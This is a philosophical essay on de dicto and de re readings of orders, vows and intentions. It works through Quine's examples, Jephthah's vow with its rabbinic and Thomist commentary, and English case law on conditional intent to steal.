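# What an Agent Has Committed To: De Dicto and De Re Readings of Instructions and Intentions, and Unforeseen Consequences

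## Two ways to report what someone intends or orders

Philosophers and linguists distinguish two ways of reporting what a person believes, wants, intends or orders. A *de dicto* report (Latin for "about what is said") uses terms the person would accept. A *de re* report ("about the thing") describes what the belief, intention or order is about in the reporter's own terms, which the person may not recognise. The distinction matters whenever someone has to work out what another person has committed to. People who form an intention, make a vow or give an order describe the deed in their own words, but facts they may not know determine what those words apply to, what carrying them out involves and what else will follow.

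A household order shows the difference. A woman hosting a dinner tells her nephew, "Bring up the oldest bottle in the cellar and open it." Her husband bought that bottle as a wedding gift for friends but hasn't told her. The nephew opens it. The next morning the husband complains, "She ordered him to open the wedding gift."

The complaint is true as a de re report, because the bottle the husband calls the wedding gift is the one she ordered the nephew to open; no other bottle would have fit her words. It is false as a de dicto report, because she would never have described her order that way, and if she had known about the gift, she would presumably have asked for something else. English uses the same sentence for both readings, so husband and wife can both be right.

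### Sloops and spies

The modern discussion began when Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, asked what someone means by "I want a sloop" (a sloop is a small sailing boat). Perhaps there is a certain sloop in the harbour that the speaker longs for. Or perhaps the speaker wants "mere relief from slooplessness", and any sloop will do. Logical notation shows the difference by the position of one symbol. Read ∃x as "there is something, call it x, such that":

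∃x (x is a sloop and I wish that I have x)

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop and I have x)

When ∃x comes before the wish, the sentence means "there is a sloop that I wish I had", so the speaker is saying that the sloop exists and that the wish is about it. When ∃x is inside the wish, the sentence means "I wish that I had some sloop or other", which can be true even if no sloops exist. Spanish marks the same difference in the verb. Someone looking for *un perro que habla* is looking for a certain dog that talks, while someone looking for *un perro que hable* would be happy with any talking dog, if there is one.

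Belief works the same way:

∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

The formula with ∃x at the front means that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. The other means only that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* notes that Ralph would interest the FBI only if he suspected a particular person.

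Quine did not think the front-loaded formula could stand as written, and he told a story to explain why. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and suspects him of spying. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy? If we say yes, we credit Ralph with a belief he sincerely denies. If we go only by the sentences Ralph would accept, we can say he believes the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe the man at the beach is one. But then we no longer report any relation between Ralph and an actual man.

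The proposed solution keeps both kinds of report but gives them different structures. A de dicto report relates Ralph to a complete proposition, such as that the man in the brown hat is a spy. A de re report relates Ralph to a man and a property, as in "Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy." Ortcutt's name stands outside the part of the report that gives Ralph's thought, so any other correct name or description of him can replace it. Philosophers still dispute whether belief needs two structures or only a choice of where to put the quantifier ∃x.

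Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not. Quine refused to infer that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy. Ralph is rational but hasn't realized that he saw the same man twice. Orders can conflict in the same way. Suppose the woman at the dinner had known that there was a wedding gift somewhere in the cellar, and had added, "But don't touch the wedding gift." She would have ordered her nephew to open a certain bottle and forbidden him to open that same bottle, even though her own thoughts were consistent. Her nephew would have been unable to obey both orders.

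### Three contrasts that look like one

Whether someone has a particular object in mind is independent of whether a report of what they want uses their words or the reporter's. Fodor's (1970) linguistics thesis, *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts*, showed this with the sentence "Charley wants to buy a coat like Bill's." Charley may or may not have a particular coat in mind, and in either case he may or may not himself describe what he wants as a coat like Bill's, so the sentence has four readings.

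| | Charley would say "a coat like Bill's" | Only the reporter would say it |
|---|---|---|
| **Charley wants a particular coat** | He has found a coat and wants it as one like Bill's | He has found a coat, and may never have heard of Bill |
| **Any coat of the kind will do** | He admired Bill's coat and wants one like it | He has settled on a kind of coat, with no idea that Bill's is of that kind |

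The rows contrast specific readings, such as wanting a particular sloop, with non-specific ones, such as wanting some sloop or other. The columns differ in whether a reporter may replace one term with another term for the same thing. Suppose Tom is Jim's best friend, and Mary realises that Tom is a bus driver. We may report that she realises Jim's best friend is a bus driver only if we mean it de re, since she may not know that Tom and Jim are friends. Fodor suggests that Quine overlooked the independence of these two distinctions because his examples used "someone", which contains no description to replace.

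Reports also differ in whose point of view their descriptions express. Crawford (2012), in *De Re and De Dicto Explanation of Action*, describes a de dicto report as a pretence in which the reporter speaks as if the world were as the other person takes it to be. In a de re report, the reporter drops the pretence and describes the world as he himself takes it to be. Robert Brandom has built a theory of reports on this difference in perspective. The difference suggests that a description that can't be swapped for another description of the same thing expresses only the believer's point of view, and the reporter merely passes it on.

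Fodor denies this, arguing that a report can express the reporter's view of the facts even when one description can't be swapped for another of the same thing. If "Charley assumed that the book which was burned was not burned" is read as giving Charley's own muddled thought, the reporter can add, "Silly old Charley. Of course it was burned," but she can't sensibly add, "Of course it wasn't burned." She has vouched for the description herself, even while ascribing it to Charley. The argument holds for descriptions of particular things after verbs like "believe". Verbs of saying are different, because a reporter may repeat what Charley said without endorsing any of it. They also differ over slips of the tongue. If Charley says that Stephanie prevaricates so much that she is always late for school, a reporter can fairly claim that he *said* so, but not that he *believes* it, since he evidently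 meant "procrastinates".

Ordering involves both saying something and wanting something, so "She ordered him to open the oldest bottle" may report either her words or what she wanted. If she said "the oldest bottle" but was thinking only of the reds, a report of her words will differ from a report of what she wanted. Many arguments about what somebody "really" ordered are about which of these to report.

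The woman who gave the dinner order may have had a particular bottle in mind, such as a dusty one she noticed last week. But if she had never been down to the cellar and meant whichever bottle proved to be the oldest, it is less clear whether the husband can say that she ordered the nephew, of the wedding gift, to open it. There is reason to hesitate over similar reports of belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally has never looked inside Disneyland, but she works out from general considerations that exactly one visitor must be there today and that any visitor there would be happy. The visitor is Bill. It seems wrong to say that Sally believes of Bill that he is happy, because nothing in her thinking is connected to Bill in particular. Brenda, who has watched from her hotel window as Bill enjoyed himself, does have such a belief. Some philosophers accept the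 report about Sally anyway, while others require a closer link between the believer and the thing the belief is about.

This doubt matters less for orders. Sally need not do anything to Bill, but the nephew has to open a bottle, and only one is "the oldest bottle in the cellar", so he would disobey by opening any other. The husband's complaint can therefore be true as a report of what the order covered even if his wife had no particular bottle in mind, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence of what she was thinking.

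### One action, many descriptions

What people do raises the same problem as what they say. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) describes a man who is sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. These are all descriptions of one action, and he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's.

Her test for an intentional action is whether the question "Why?", meant as a request for the agent's reason, applies to it. "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" doesn't apply if the man can honestly answer, "I was not aware I was doing that." So an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. An *intentional description* is one under which the agent had a reason to act. Some of the remaining descriptions add a circumstance, such as who owns the plank. "Opening the wedding gift"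 does this for what the nephew did. Others, called *consequential descriptions*, describe the action by its result, as "spoiling the husband's plans" does.

People also do things they do not intend. Davidson's 1971 essay "Agency", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), separates three ways of spilling coffee. A man may spill his coffee on purpose. He may tip out his cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is his action though he did not intend it. Or someone may jog his arm, in which case the spilling is not his action. In the second case, the man is the agent because what he did was intentional under some description. Likewise, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, though these are the same killing. The same is true of mistakes about orders. Nobody can intentionally misinterpret an order,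 though someone can pretend to. But a person who misinterprets an order is interpreting it and trying to get it right, so misinterpreting it is something he does.

Whether someone did a thing intentionally depends on how it is described, just as a de dicto report depends on its wording, but whether he did it at all does not. Davidson adds that we usually mention an agent's intention to excuse or justify him, and his agency to accuse him or assign responsibility. The husband accuses and the wife excuses, though both are talking about the same order. Crawford draws a similar distinction between what a person is trying to do and what he is doing. When the medieval philosopher Abelard married Heloise, he was also doing something that would bring about his own castration. His own view of the matter explains the marriage, but explaining how he came to bring about the castration requires describing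 his situation in terms he did not have.

An action also gains new descriptions as its effects unfold. Suppose Peter opens a door, which startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can now say that Peter opened the door, startled Paul, or killed Paul. Joel Feinberg named this the *accordion effect*, because one can squeeze the description of an action down to a movement or stretch it out to include distant results. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner 2013) reviews the debate and sets out the effect's limits. For Feinberg, stretching the description requires a suitable verb. "Kill" includes causing a death, but English has no verb "to accident" for someone who runs a stop light and causes a crash. Michael Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial, and preferred Davidson's simpler principle that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Fockner replies that Feinberg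 was working in the opposite direction, starting from verbs such as "kill" to show the causal claim they contain.

One of the limits reflects a real difference between doing something and causing someone else to do it, not just a quirk of vocabulary. If I cause another person to move his finger, I have not moved it. Likewise, the woman at the dinner caused the bottle to be opened, but her nephew opened it. When one person gives an order and another carries it out, the causal chain runs through the second person's decision, and often no single verb covers the whole chain.

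### Results, and who answers for them

Extending a description to include a result does not settle whether the agent could have expected it. A result is *unforeseen* if the agent did not expect it, and *unforeseeable* if no reasonable person in the agent's place would have expected it. Most of the arguments are about results that were unforeseen but foreseeable. The commentary in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, an annotated selection from her writings, says that before holding someone responsible under a description we should ask whether they "knew (or should have known)" that it fitted. Suppose a card reading "For the happy couple" hung from the neck of the bottle. The woman upstairs could not have known about it, but her nephew had it in his hand, so the same loss of the gift was unforeseeable for her and foreseeable for him. Side effects that the agent does foresee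 raise a different question, whether we intend everything we knowingly bring about. Audi (2017), in *The Scope of Intention*, answers that we do not. For example, a caller at 7 a.m. may believe that the phone will wake a teenager without intending to wake the teenager.

In its weakest sense, "responsible" means only "caused", as when someone says that a low-pressure system is responsible for the bad weather. A person is *answerable* for a result when others may properly call on them to explain it, make it good or face judgement for it. Being answerable takes more than causing the result, but it does not require being to blame. The woman may well owe her husband an explanation and the couple another bottle, although she did nothing careless. She would be to blame if she was at fault, for instance if she had not listened when her husband warned her that there was a gift in the cellar. If the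 nephew read the card and pulled the cork anyway, he certainly bears some blame, and it is much less clear whether she must answer for his choice as well as for her order.

Any order, vow, law or intention raises three questions. The first is what its words cover, which depends on the facts as well as on what the *issuer*, the person who gave the order or made the vow or law, had in mind. The second is what its *endorsed purpose* requires, meaning the end as the agent describes it and has reason to pursue it. A *requirement* of that purpose is something that must be done, in the actual circumstances, for the purpose to succeed, whether or not the agent knew it. A *mere consequence* follows from the action but does nothing to achieve the purpose. Drawing a cork was a requirement of serving wine, and leaving the couple without a present was a mere consequence. Opening the wedding gift is harder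 to classify. If the woman's purpose was to serve the oldest bottle in the house, the purpose required it, but if she only wanted a good old wine for her guests, another bottle might have done. The third question is who is responsible for what the words covered and the action caused without anyone having meant it.

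## Jephthah's vow: promising whatever comes out of the door

When the woman at the dinner asked for the oldest bottle in the cellar, that bottle was already on its shelf. A person can also promise to do something to whatever turns out to fit a description, before events have determined what that will be. The best-known example is Jephthah's vow in the Book of Judges.

Jephthah is a warrior from Gilead, the son of a prostitute. His half-brothers have driven him out to keep him from inheriting, and he lives by raiding until the Ammonites attack and the elders of Gilead ask him to come back as their commander. Before the battle, he vows that if God gives him victory over the Ammonites, "whatever comes out of the door of my house" to greet him on his safe return will belong to God and "shall be offered by me as a burnt offering" (translation reproduced in *Shoftim 11*, Uhrbach 2022).

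Jephthah routs the Ammonites across twenty towns. When he reaches home, his daughter, his only child, comes out to meet him, dancing with a hand drum. He tears his clothes and tells her, "I have uttered a vow to the LORD and I cannot retract." She answers that he must do as he vowed, and asks only for two months in the hills with her companions to mourn her virginity. She then returns, "and he did to her as he had vowed." After that, the young women of Israel lament her for four days every year. The narrator offers no opinion on any of this, although according to the notes in USCCB's *Judges, Chapter 11*, biblical writers who report child sacrifice usually condemn it strongly, and the law of Moses forbids it.

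### What the vow covered

With ∀x read as "whatever x may be", the vow has this form:

Jephthah vows that ∀x (if x comes out to meet him, he will offer x)

Jephthah's vow does not mention his daughter. "Jephthah vowed to offer his daughter" is therefore false as a de dicto report, and he would have rejected it with horror on the day he spoke. The de re report is more complicated than in the case of the bottle, because nobody had yet come out of the door. On that day, it was true of the girl only that her father had vowed to offer her if she came out to meet him, and the same was true of every servant and animal in the house. When she came through the door, she met the condition and became the one he had vowed to offer.

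Jephthah knew that his daughter lived in his house. He could also have known that she might come out dancing, since women greet King Saul that way after a victory in the First Book of Samuel. But a person can accept a general statement and know all the facts that bring a particular case under it without connecting the two.

It is uncertain what Jephthah expected to meet, partly because the Hebrew phrase means roughly "that which comes out" and can apply to a person or an animal. The Catholic translation that USCCB publishes has "whoever". AlHaTorah's *Yiftach's Vow*, a survey of Jewish interpretations, reports that most of the early rabbis thought he had an animal in mind. It also gives the modern commentator M. Hattin's case that he had a person in mind. Hattin argues that wherever else the Hebrew Bible speaks of someone "coming out to meet" another, both are human, and that livestock would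 more likely be in a pen than behind the doors of the house. If Hattin is right, Jephthah expected to kill somebody, perhaps a servant, and was appalled only at who it was. His torn clothes show that he had not expected his daughter, which is consistent with either reading.

### Was he bound, and was he at fault?

In the Talmud (Ta'anit, translated on Sefaria), Rabbi Shmuel bar Naḥmani reports Rabbi Yonatan's saying that three people made improper requests of God. Abraham's servant Eliezer, sent to find a wife for Isaac, asked that she be the girl who offered water to him and his camels, though such a girl might have been lame or blind. Saul promised his daughter to whoever killed Goliath, but the killer might have been a slave. Jephthah's vow might have applied to an unclean animal, which nobody may sacrifice. All three made the same mistake, but only Jephthah suffered for it, since Eliezer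 met Rebecca and Saul got David as a son-in-law. Rabbi Yonatan objects to the wording of the vow, so his complaint would hold even if Jephthah's daughter had not been the one to come out.

In Genesis Rabbah, a collection of rabbinic commentary from the third to fifth centuries, two rabbis disagree about what Jephthah owed, but neither thinks he owed his daughter's life. In the passage, which Lockshin translates in *Peshat, Midrash and Halakhah VIII*, Resh Lakish argues that he owed nothing, because of a rule that anyone who dedicates an unclean or blemished animal as a sacrifice "has said nothing". Rabbi Yohanan thinks he owed his daughter's value in money. According to the same passage, the high priest Phinehas could have annulled the vow, but each man thought it beneath him to go to the other. A vow that was void from the start would not have needed annulling, so this is a separate answer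 from Resh Lakish's, but on either one Jephthah was wrong to say that he could not go back.

In another rabbinic collection, the Tanhuma, the daughter argues the point herself. As Kadari recounts in *Jephthah's Daughter*, she tells her father that the Torah prescribes offerings of cattle, not of people. He replies that his vow was in general terms. She answers that Jacob also made a general vow, to give God a tenth of everything God gave him, and then had twelve sons but sacrificed none of them. This is a good reply because she grants that her father's words were general, but shows with an undisputed example that general words need not cover everything that literally fits them.

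Several medieval commentators denied that Jephthah killed his daughter. David Kimhi, following his father, read the Hebrew letter that joins the two halves of the vow as "or" instead of "and", as it must be read in the law against striking one's father or mother. Jephthah would then have vowed to burn whatever came out if it was fit for sacrifice, and otherwise to dedicate it to God. Kimhi also noticed that the daughter mourns her virginity and not her life. On this reading, Jephthah shut her away unmarried for life, and grieved because he would have no grandchildren and would hardly see her.

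Nachmanides, writing in the thirteenth century, called the celibacy reading "empty words". The prophet Samuel's mother gave him to God, yet nobody required him to be celibate. Nachmanides argued that no one has the power to vow that other people will live in celibacy, any more than the power to sacrifice them. He thought that Jephthah did kill his daughter, wrongly believing that a commander's wartime vow could condemn people to death. Modern scholarship also tends to conclude that she was killed. Robinson (2004), in *The Story of Jephthah and his Daughter*, finds that Jephthah probably sacrificed her and that the text gives too little support for perpetual virginity. Nachmanides's objection applies to both readings, since in both Jephthah gives away a life that is not his.

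Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known Christian answer in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the article titled *Whether a vow should always be about a better good* in CCEL's edition. Aquinas argues that a vow is a promise to God, and that nobody can validly vow to do something sinful in itself, because God accepts only virtuous acts. But a vow can be good in itself and still turn out badly, as Jephthah's would if he met something unlawful to sacrifice, "such as an ass or a human being". He must not keep the vow in that case. Aquinas therefore judges that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow, "through lack of discretion", and wicked to keep it. He credits this verdict to Jerome, though CCEL's edition traces the quotation to the twelfth-century writer Peter Comestor.

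### Herod's oath

Aquinas treats King Herod's oath in a similar way. A girl's dancing at his feast delighted Herod, and he swore to give her whatever she asked for. Prompted by her mother, she asked for the head of John the Baptist, and Herod had John killed. In *Whether an oath has a binding force*, also from CCEL, Aquinas argues that the oath could have been lawful when Herod swore it, provided that the girl asked for something it was right to grant, but that fulfilling it was unlawful. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, in *Of Perjury*, he states the general rule that anyone who promises to do another person's will does so on the understood condition that the thing commanded is lawful and virtuous, and not unbearable or immoderate.

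In Mark's Gospel, Herod does state a limit, offering the girl anything up to half his kingdom. He had thought about how much she might ask for but not about what kind of thing. It would be absurd to infer from his limit that he meant to include murder.

Aquinas classes the request as "some new and unforeseen emergency", which seems generous to Herod, since the girl did exactly what he had invited her to do. Jephthah let chance, or God, determine what he would have to give, whereas Herod left the choice to a person, who could use his promise for her own ends. A man who promises "anything you ask" has to consider what the other person might want, and what anyone who might influence her, such as her mother, might want.

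### How far an open-ended promise reaches

Jephthah believed that his vow bound him to anything that fit its description. This view has some merit, because a promise to give whatever comes out of the door is a bolder offer than a promise to give a sheep. The person who makes it risks having to give up something he values more, as Jephthah would have had to burn his best bull if it had wandered out. He takes no such risk if he can withdraw whenever he would lose too much. Sidgwick observes in *Methods of Ethics* that people scarcely think a promise stops binding because it was foolish and the promiser loses more by it than the other party gains, though many would make an exception where the sacrifice is extreme.

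The daughter is different because she had promised nothing. Sidgwick records general agreement that no promise can make it right to harm someone. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius argued that a promise gets its force from the promiser's own power over the thing promised, and so extends no further than that power (discussed in Owens 2016, *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*). Jephthah had the right to give away his own bull, but not his neighbour's goat or his daughter's life.

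Another account holds that promises carry unspoken exceptions. The philosopher W. D. Ross remarked that conversation would be very tedious if people had to state every condition of a promise. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind try to explain where these conditions come from. They argue that someone who makes a promise communicates a reason for doing the thing for the other person's sake, and that this reason is the "point" of the promise. She must then either do the thing in a way that the point favours or do something else that it clearly favours at least as much. If Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can spot her in a crowd, she may wear an equally bright yellow coat instead, provided she tells him in time. If Leo promises Karen a model ship for her collection, but she sells the collection and wants the ship for kindling, he need not give it to her.

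If this account extends to promises made to God, the point of Jephthah's vow was presumably to thank God for the victory. Killing the girl could not do that if God abhors human sacrifice, but another offering could. The danger is that the point of a promise may come to replace the promise itself. Sidgwick warned that "intention" can mean either what the other party understood the words to mean or the further ends that party hoped to achieve, and that a promiser does not normally take on those ends. Riedener and Schwind guard against this danger by requiring that a substitute be clearly at least as good. Someone who has promised to cheer up a friend by meeting him at the pub can't post him some records instead, because the friend might reasonably prefer the company.

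It is also hard to explain how a promise can contain an exception that nobody thought of. Jephthah can't have decided to exclude people if he never considered that a person might come out. We might instead ask what he would have said if someone had raised the possibility before the battle. He would surely have exempted his daughter. But if Hattin is right about the Hebrew, he would not have exempted the servants, so an exception based on his answer would not save them. Grotius's limit protects the servants too, because it depends on what anyone has the power to promise, not on what Jephthah would have wanted. Orders to other people raise the same difficulty about exceptions that nobody considered.

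English judges met the problem in the doctrine of frustration, under which a contract ends if a later event, through neither party's fault, makes performance radically different from what they agreed to. Courts used to explain this by reading an implied term into the contract, as if the parties had silently agreed on it. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban District Council*, which the House of Lords decided in 1956, a builder had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months for a fixed price. The work took twenty-two months because labour was short, and the builder argued that the contract had lapsed, so that it could charge for the real value of the work. Lord Radcliffe saw a logical difficulty in supposing that people had impliedly provided for something they neither expected nor foresaw. He asked instead whether the change was so great that a party could say, "It was not this that I promised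 to do." The builder could not say this, because it had accepted the risk of delay and extra expense when it agreed to a fixed price.

Jephthah might well have used Lord Radcliffe's words, but the doctrine would not have helped him, because nothing had changed between the vow and the homecoming. He won, he came home and somebody came out of his house, just as he had imagined. Sidgwick distinguishes cases where circumstances have changed from cases where they are "precisely the same" and only the promiser's view of them has altered. Jephthah's case is the second kind. A court would still refuse to enforce his promise, but it would do so because the promise had become one to kill someone, whether or not anybody had foreseen this.

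Perhaps the vow did bind Jephthah, but he still ought to have broken it. Philosophers widely accept that promises create obligations which other considerations can outweigh (Liberman 2020). The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw no contradiction in saying that I have an obligation to someone to do something but ought not to do it. Owens defends this view, and is inclined to think that our other duties do not limit what we can bind ourselves to do. He holds that an obligation gives us a reason to act, rules certain considerations out of our deliberation, and makes guilt and blame appropriate if we fail. I may be right to break a lunch date with you because my child is waiting outside school, but I have still let you down and owe you an apology.

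This works well for the lunch promise but less well for a promise to commit murder. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Uma promises Theo to kill Vincent, his rival for a job. They deny that she acquires any obligation to kill, even an outweighed one, because the wrongness of killing prevents the promise from strengthening her reason to do it. But helping Theo find work is a legitimate aim, so she may still owe him something, such as proofreading his application. Their account seems better here, because it is hard to believe that Theo could complain of being wronged if Uma didn't kill Vincent. It also matches Rabbi Yohanan's ruling. Jephthah never owed God his daughter's death, but he still owed something in return for the victory he had asked for and received.

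### The choice of words and the killing

Aquinas calls Jephthah foolish for making the vow and wicked for keeping it, at least two months later, when he knew more. The wording of the vow should be judged by what he could have seen before the battle. Even without foreseeing that his daughter would come out, he could have noticed that "whatever comes out" included things he had no business offering, and that adding "of my flocks" would have excluded them. If he was thinking of animals, he was careless in a way that Eliezer and Saul got away with. If he was expecting a person, his fault was being prepared to kill someone, whoever it turned out to be, rather than carelessness.

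When Jephthah carried out the vow, he could no longer plead that he had not foreseen the result. Before the battle, only someone else could have described his commitment as "offering his daughter", but by the time he carried it out, he would have described it that way himself. At most he could plead ignorance of the law, and the rabbis of the Tanhuma rejected that plea because he could have studied it. In Genesis Rabbah, Phinehas shares the guilt, although he had no part in making the vow. He loses his gift of divine inspiration for failing to go and annul it.

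Carelessness at the start can still affect what a person must answer for later. Owens reports that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson thought only an earlier fault, such as borrowing more than they could repay, could put people in a position where they were to blame whatever they did. Owens disagrees, because promises can come into conflict by bad luck, but Jephthah fits their description well. If he had spared his daughter, he would still have had to answer to God for a careless vow, which was a reason to go to Phinehas but not a reason to kill her.

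## The thief and the handbag: intending to take whatever is worth taking

Jephthah learned what he had vowed to give up only when he got home. A thief who searches a stranger's bag for something worth taking has also chosen a description without knowing what fits it. In the 1970s, English courts had to decide whether such a thief intends to steal the things actually in the bag.

### The handbag, the holdall and the till

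A man called Easom picked up a handbag in a cinema, searched it and put it back with everything still inside. It belonged to a plain-clothes policewoman, who had tied it to her wrist with thread. Prosecutors charged him with stealing the bag and its contents, which they listed as a purse, a notebook, a pen, some tissues and some cosmetics. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1971 because, according to Digestible Notes' *Theft and Robbery cases*, he had intended only to steal something worth stealing. Lord Justice Edmund Davies compared him to a dishonest postal sorter, who has stolen nothing if he picks up a pile of letters meaning to steal any registered ones, finds none and puts the pile back. The court would not convict Easom of attempted theft either, since he had never meant to keep any of the things on the list.

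In *R v Husseyn* (1977), police saw one of two men open the back door of a parked van. The van contained a holdall of valuable diving equipment, and prosecutors charged the men with attempting to steal the equipment. The trial judge told the jury they could convict if the men meant to look in the holdall and take the contents if they were valuable. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong. Lord Scarman said that someone who has it in mind "to steal only if what he finds is worth stealing" does not have "a present intention to steal".

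Taken literally, this remark would acquit many burglars, who seldom know what they will find. But the Theft Act 1968, quoted in Storey and Lidbury's *Burglary*, defines the offence more broadly, so that a person commits it by entering a building as a trespasser with intent to steal "anything in the building". In *R v Walkington* (1979), a man went behind a counter in a department store and opened a till, which was empty. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for burglary. He had gone there to steal, and the judges thought it unreal to ask whether he meant to do so only if the till held money, or only if it held enough.

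Trial judges had meanwhile relied on *Husseyn* to direct the acquittal of two other men. A grocer had caught one of them on the stairs to the grocer's home above the shop. The man first told police that he had come to steal £2,000, then that he was just going to take something. The other had been trying to get in through a householder's French windows to see if there was anything lying around. The Attorney General referred both cases to the Court of Appeal, which can rule on a point of law after an acquittal without undoing it. In June 1979 the court ruled that intending to steal only what he might find did not entitle either man to an acquittal. It explained *Husseyn* as a case about the wording of the charge. It thought that even Easom could have been convicted of attempting to steal some or all of the handbag's contents.

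### Two readings of "he intended to steal the contents"

Anderson (2014), in *Misreading like a Lawyer*, argues that lawyers tend to notice only one of the two literal readings of a sentence with a verb such as "intend". In Easom's case, with ∀x as in Jephthah's vow, the two are:

∀x (if x is in the bag, Easom intends that he steals x)

Easom intends that ∀x (if x is in the bag and worth taking, he steals x)

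The first formula is false because it attributes to him an intention to steal each item in the bag, and he had no intention to steal the tissues. The second describes a single general intention, and is true. By listing the items, the prosecutors had undertaken to prove the first. A charge of attempting to steal "some or all of the contents" requires them to prove only that he meant to steal something from the bag, not which thing.

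Campbell (1982), in *Conditional intention*, calls this solution the "unspecific indictment doctrine" (an indictment is the formal charge). It doesn't require prosecutors to use the thief's own words. Campbell observes that the law does not seem to treat the accused's description of his intention as privileged. A man who meant to take "the gold watch" can't escape the charge because it calls the watch Mr Smith's. The difficulty in Easom's case was with the items themselves, since he would not have wanted the tissues under any name.

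*Husseyn* is harder to defend than *Easom*, because the diving equipment was valuable. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff tests what someone intends by asking what would have made the action a failure. He imagines a man who wants only to get out of London and boards the first available plane, knowing that it is bound for Manchester. If it lands at Luton instead, his escape has not failed, so he did not intend to go to Manchester. By this test, the men at the van did not intend to get diving equipment, because a bag of cameras would have suited them just as well.

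But this shows only what they were aiming at. Their intention may have covered the diving equipment anyway, as the order at the dinner covered the wedding gift. Campbell accepts that a condition in someone's intention can come true in a way they had never thought of. If the men had resolved to take anything valuable, they had resolved to take the diving equipment, and the prosecutors could say so in a de re report. On this view, the original charge against Husseyn was sound, and only the charge against Easom needed rewording.

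### Things that were not there to steal

A general charge did not help the prosecution when the bag was empty. In *Haughton v Smith* (1973), the House of Lords held that nobody can be guilty of attempting the impossible, and a court later applied this to someone who had looked for money in an empty wallet. Walkington could not use this defence, because a burglar of his kind commits the full offence by entering intending to steal, whatever the till contains. Campbell treats impossibility as a separate problem from general intentions, since in *Husseyn* there was something valuable to steal.

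Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person who intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the offence impossible. If his intention would have been criminal had the facts been as he believed, the court must treat it as criminal. The court therefore has to describe his intention according to his beliefs, using something close to a de dicto report.

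The House of Lords did not accept this at first. Mrs Ryan had bought a cheap video recorder that she believed was stolen. In 1985 the Lords quashed her conviction for attempting to handle stolen goods because, according to Exam Papers Practice, the recorder was not stolen and everything she had done was innocent. They changed their minds a year later. Shivpuri had agreed to receive a suitcase that he thought contained prohibited drugs, but it held only snuff and harmless vegetable matter. The Lords upheld his conviction for attempt although the full offence was impossible, according to the note on LCCSA's *R v Shivpuri 1986*. He intended to deal with a drug, even though the substance he intended to deal with was harmless.

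Someone who now searches a handbag for money and finds only tissues can therefore be guilty of attempting to steal from it. He is still not guilty of attempting to steal the tissues, because if the facts had been as he hoped, he would have taken the money and left them behind. It is doubtful that a general charge can also be used for completed theft, since a completed theft has to be a theft of something. Campbell notes that only passing remarks in the 1979 References supported this use, and that the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith questioned it.

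### "I will take it if it is valuable"

Ferrero (2009) argues in *Conditional Intentions* that a conditional intention is already an intention, contrary to what Lord Scarman's remark suggests. He compares conditional intentions with conditional commands, which on one account are not in force until the condition comes true. An intention, by contrast, binds a person as soon as they form it. A thief who means to take the holdall if it is valuable has to bring what he would need to carry it away, and would be irrational to make other plans that rule out taking it. Ferrero concludes that this thief is committed to taking the holdall in fewer circumstances than a thief who wants it whatever is in it, but that his commitment is no weaker.

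Campbell makes a similar point about the strength of an intention, by which he means how unlikely someone is to change their mind. He could firmly intend to visit Disneyland if someone offered him a well-paid job in California, his family ties allowed it and he had the time. These conditions are unlikely to be met, but if they all were, little would stop him from going. Other people intend things unconditionally and give them up the next day.

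Whether the thief's intention is conditional depends partly on how we describe it. Ferrero separates conditions that make an action possible from conditions that limit when the agent is prepared to do it. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Elvira threatens to tear out Giovanni's heart if she finds him and he does not come back to her. The first condition only makes the act possible, while the second limits when she is prepared to do it, since she will spare him if he comes back.

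The grocer's burglar could not steal money that wasn't there. The condition in "I'll steal money if I find any" is therefore like Elvira's first, and he already unconditionally intends to steal money. But a thief who says "I'll take this holdall if it's valuable" could take it even if it were worthless, and has decided not to. He has an unconditional intention to steal valuables and a conditional intention about the holdall, and these are two descriptions of the same plan. Lord Scarman was right that the men at the van had no unconditional intention to steal the contents of that particular bag, but wrong to conclude that they had no present intention to steal.

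The formula for Easom's general intention also needs some care, because logicians usually count an "if" statement as true when the "if" part is false. On that reading, if the bag held nothing worth taking, Easom did what he intended by putting it back. This seems wrong, since he presumably went away disappointed. Ferrero gives the example of a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if he is still alive tomorrow. She can't carry out this intention by killing him. Ferrero argues that when the condition can no longer come true, the intention is moot, so the agent has neither fulfilled it nor failed to act on it. In *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, Klass (2009) defends the logicians' reading, at least for working out how an intention affects a person's planning, but Ferrero's account seems better for describing what the thief achieved.

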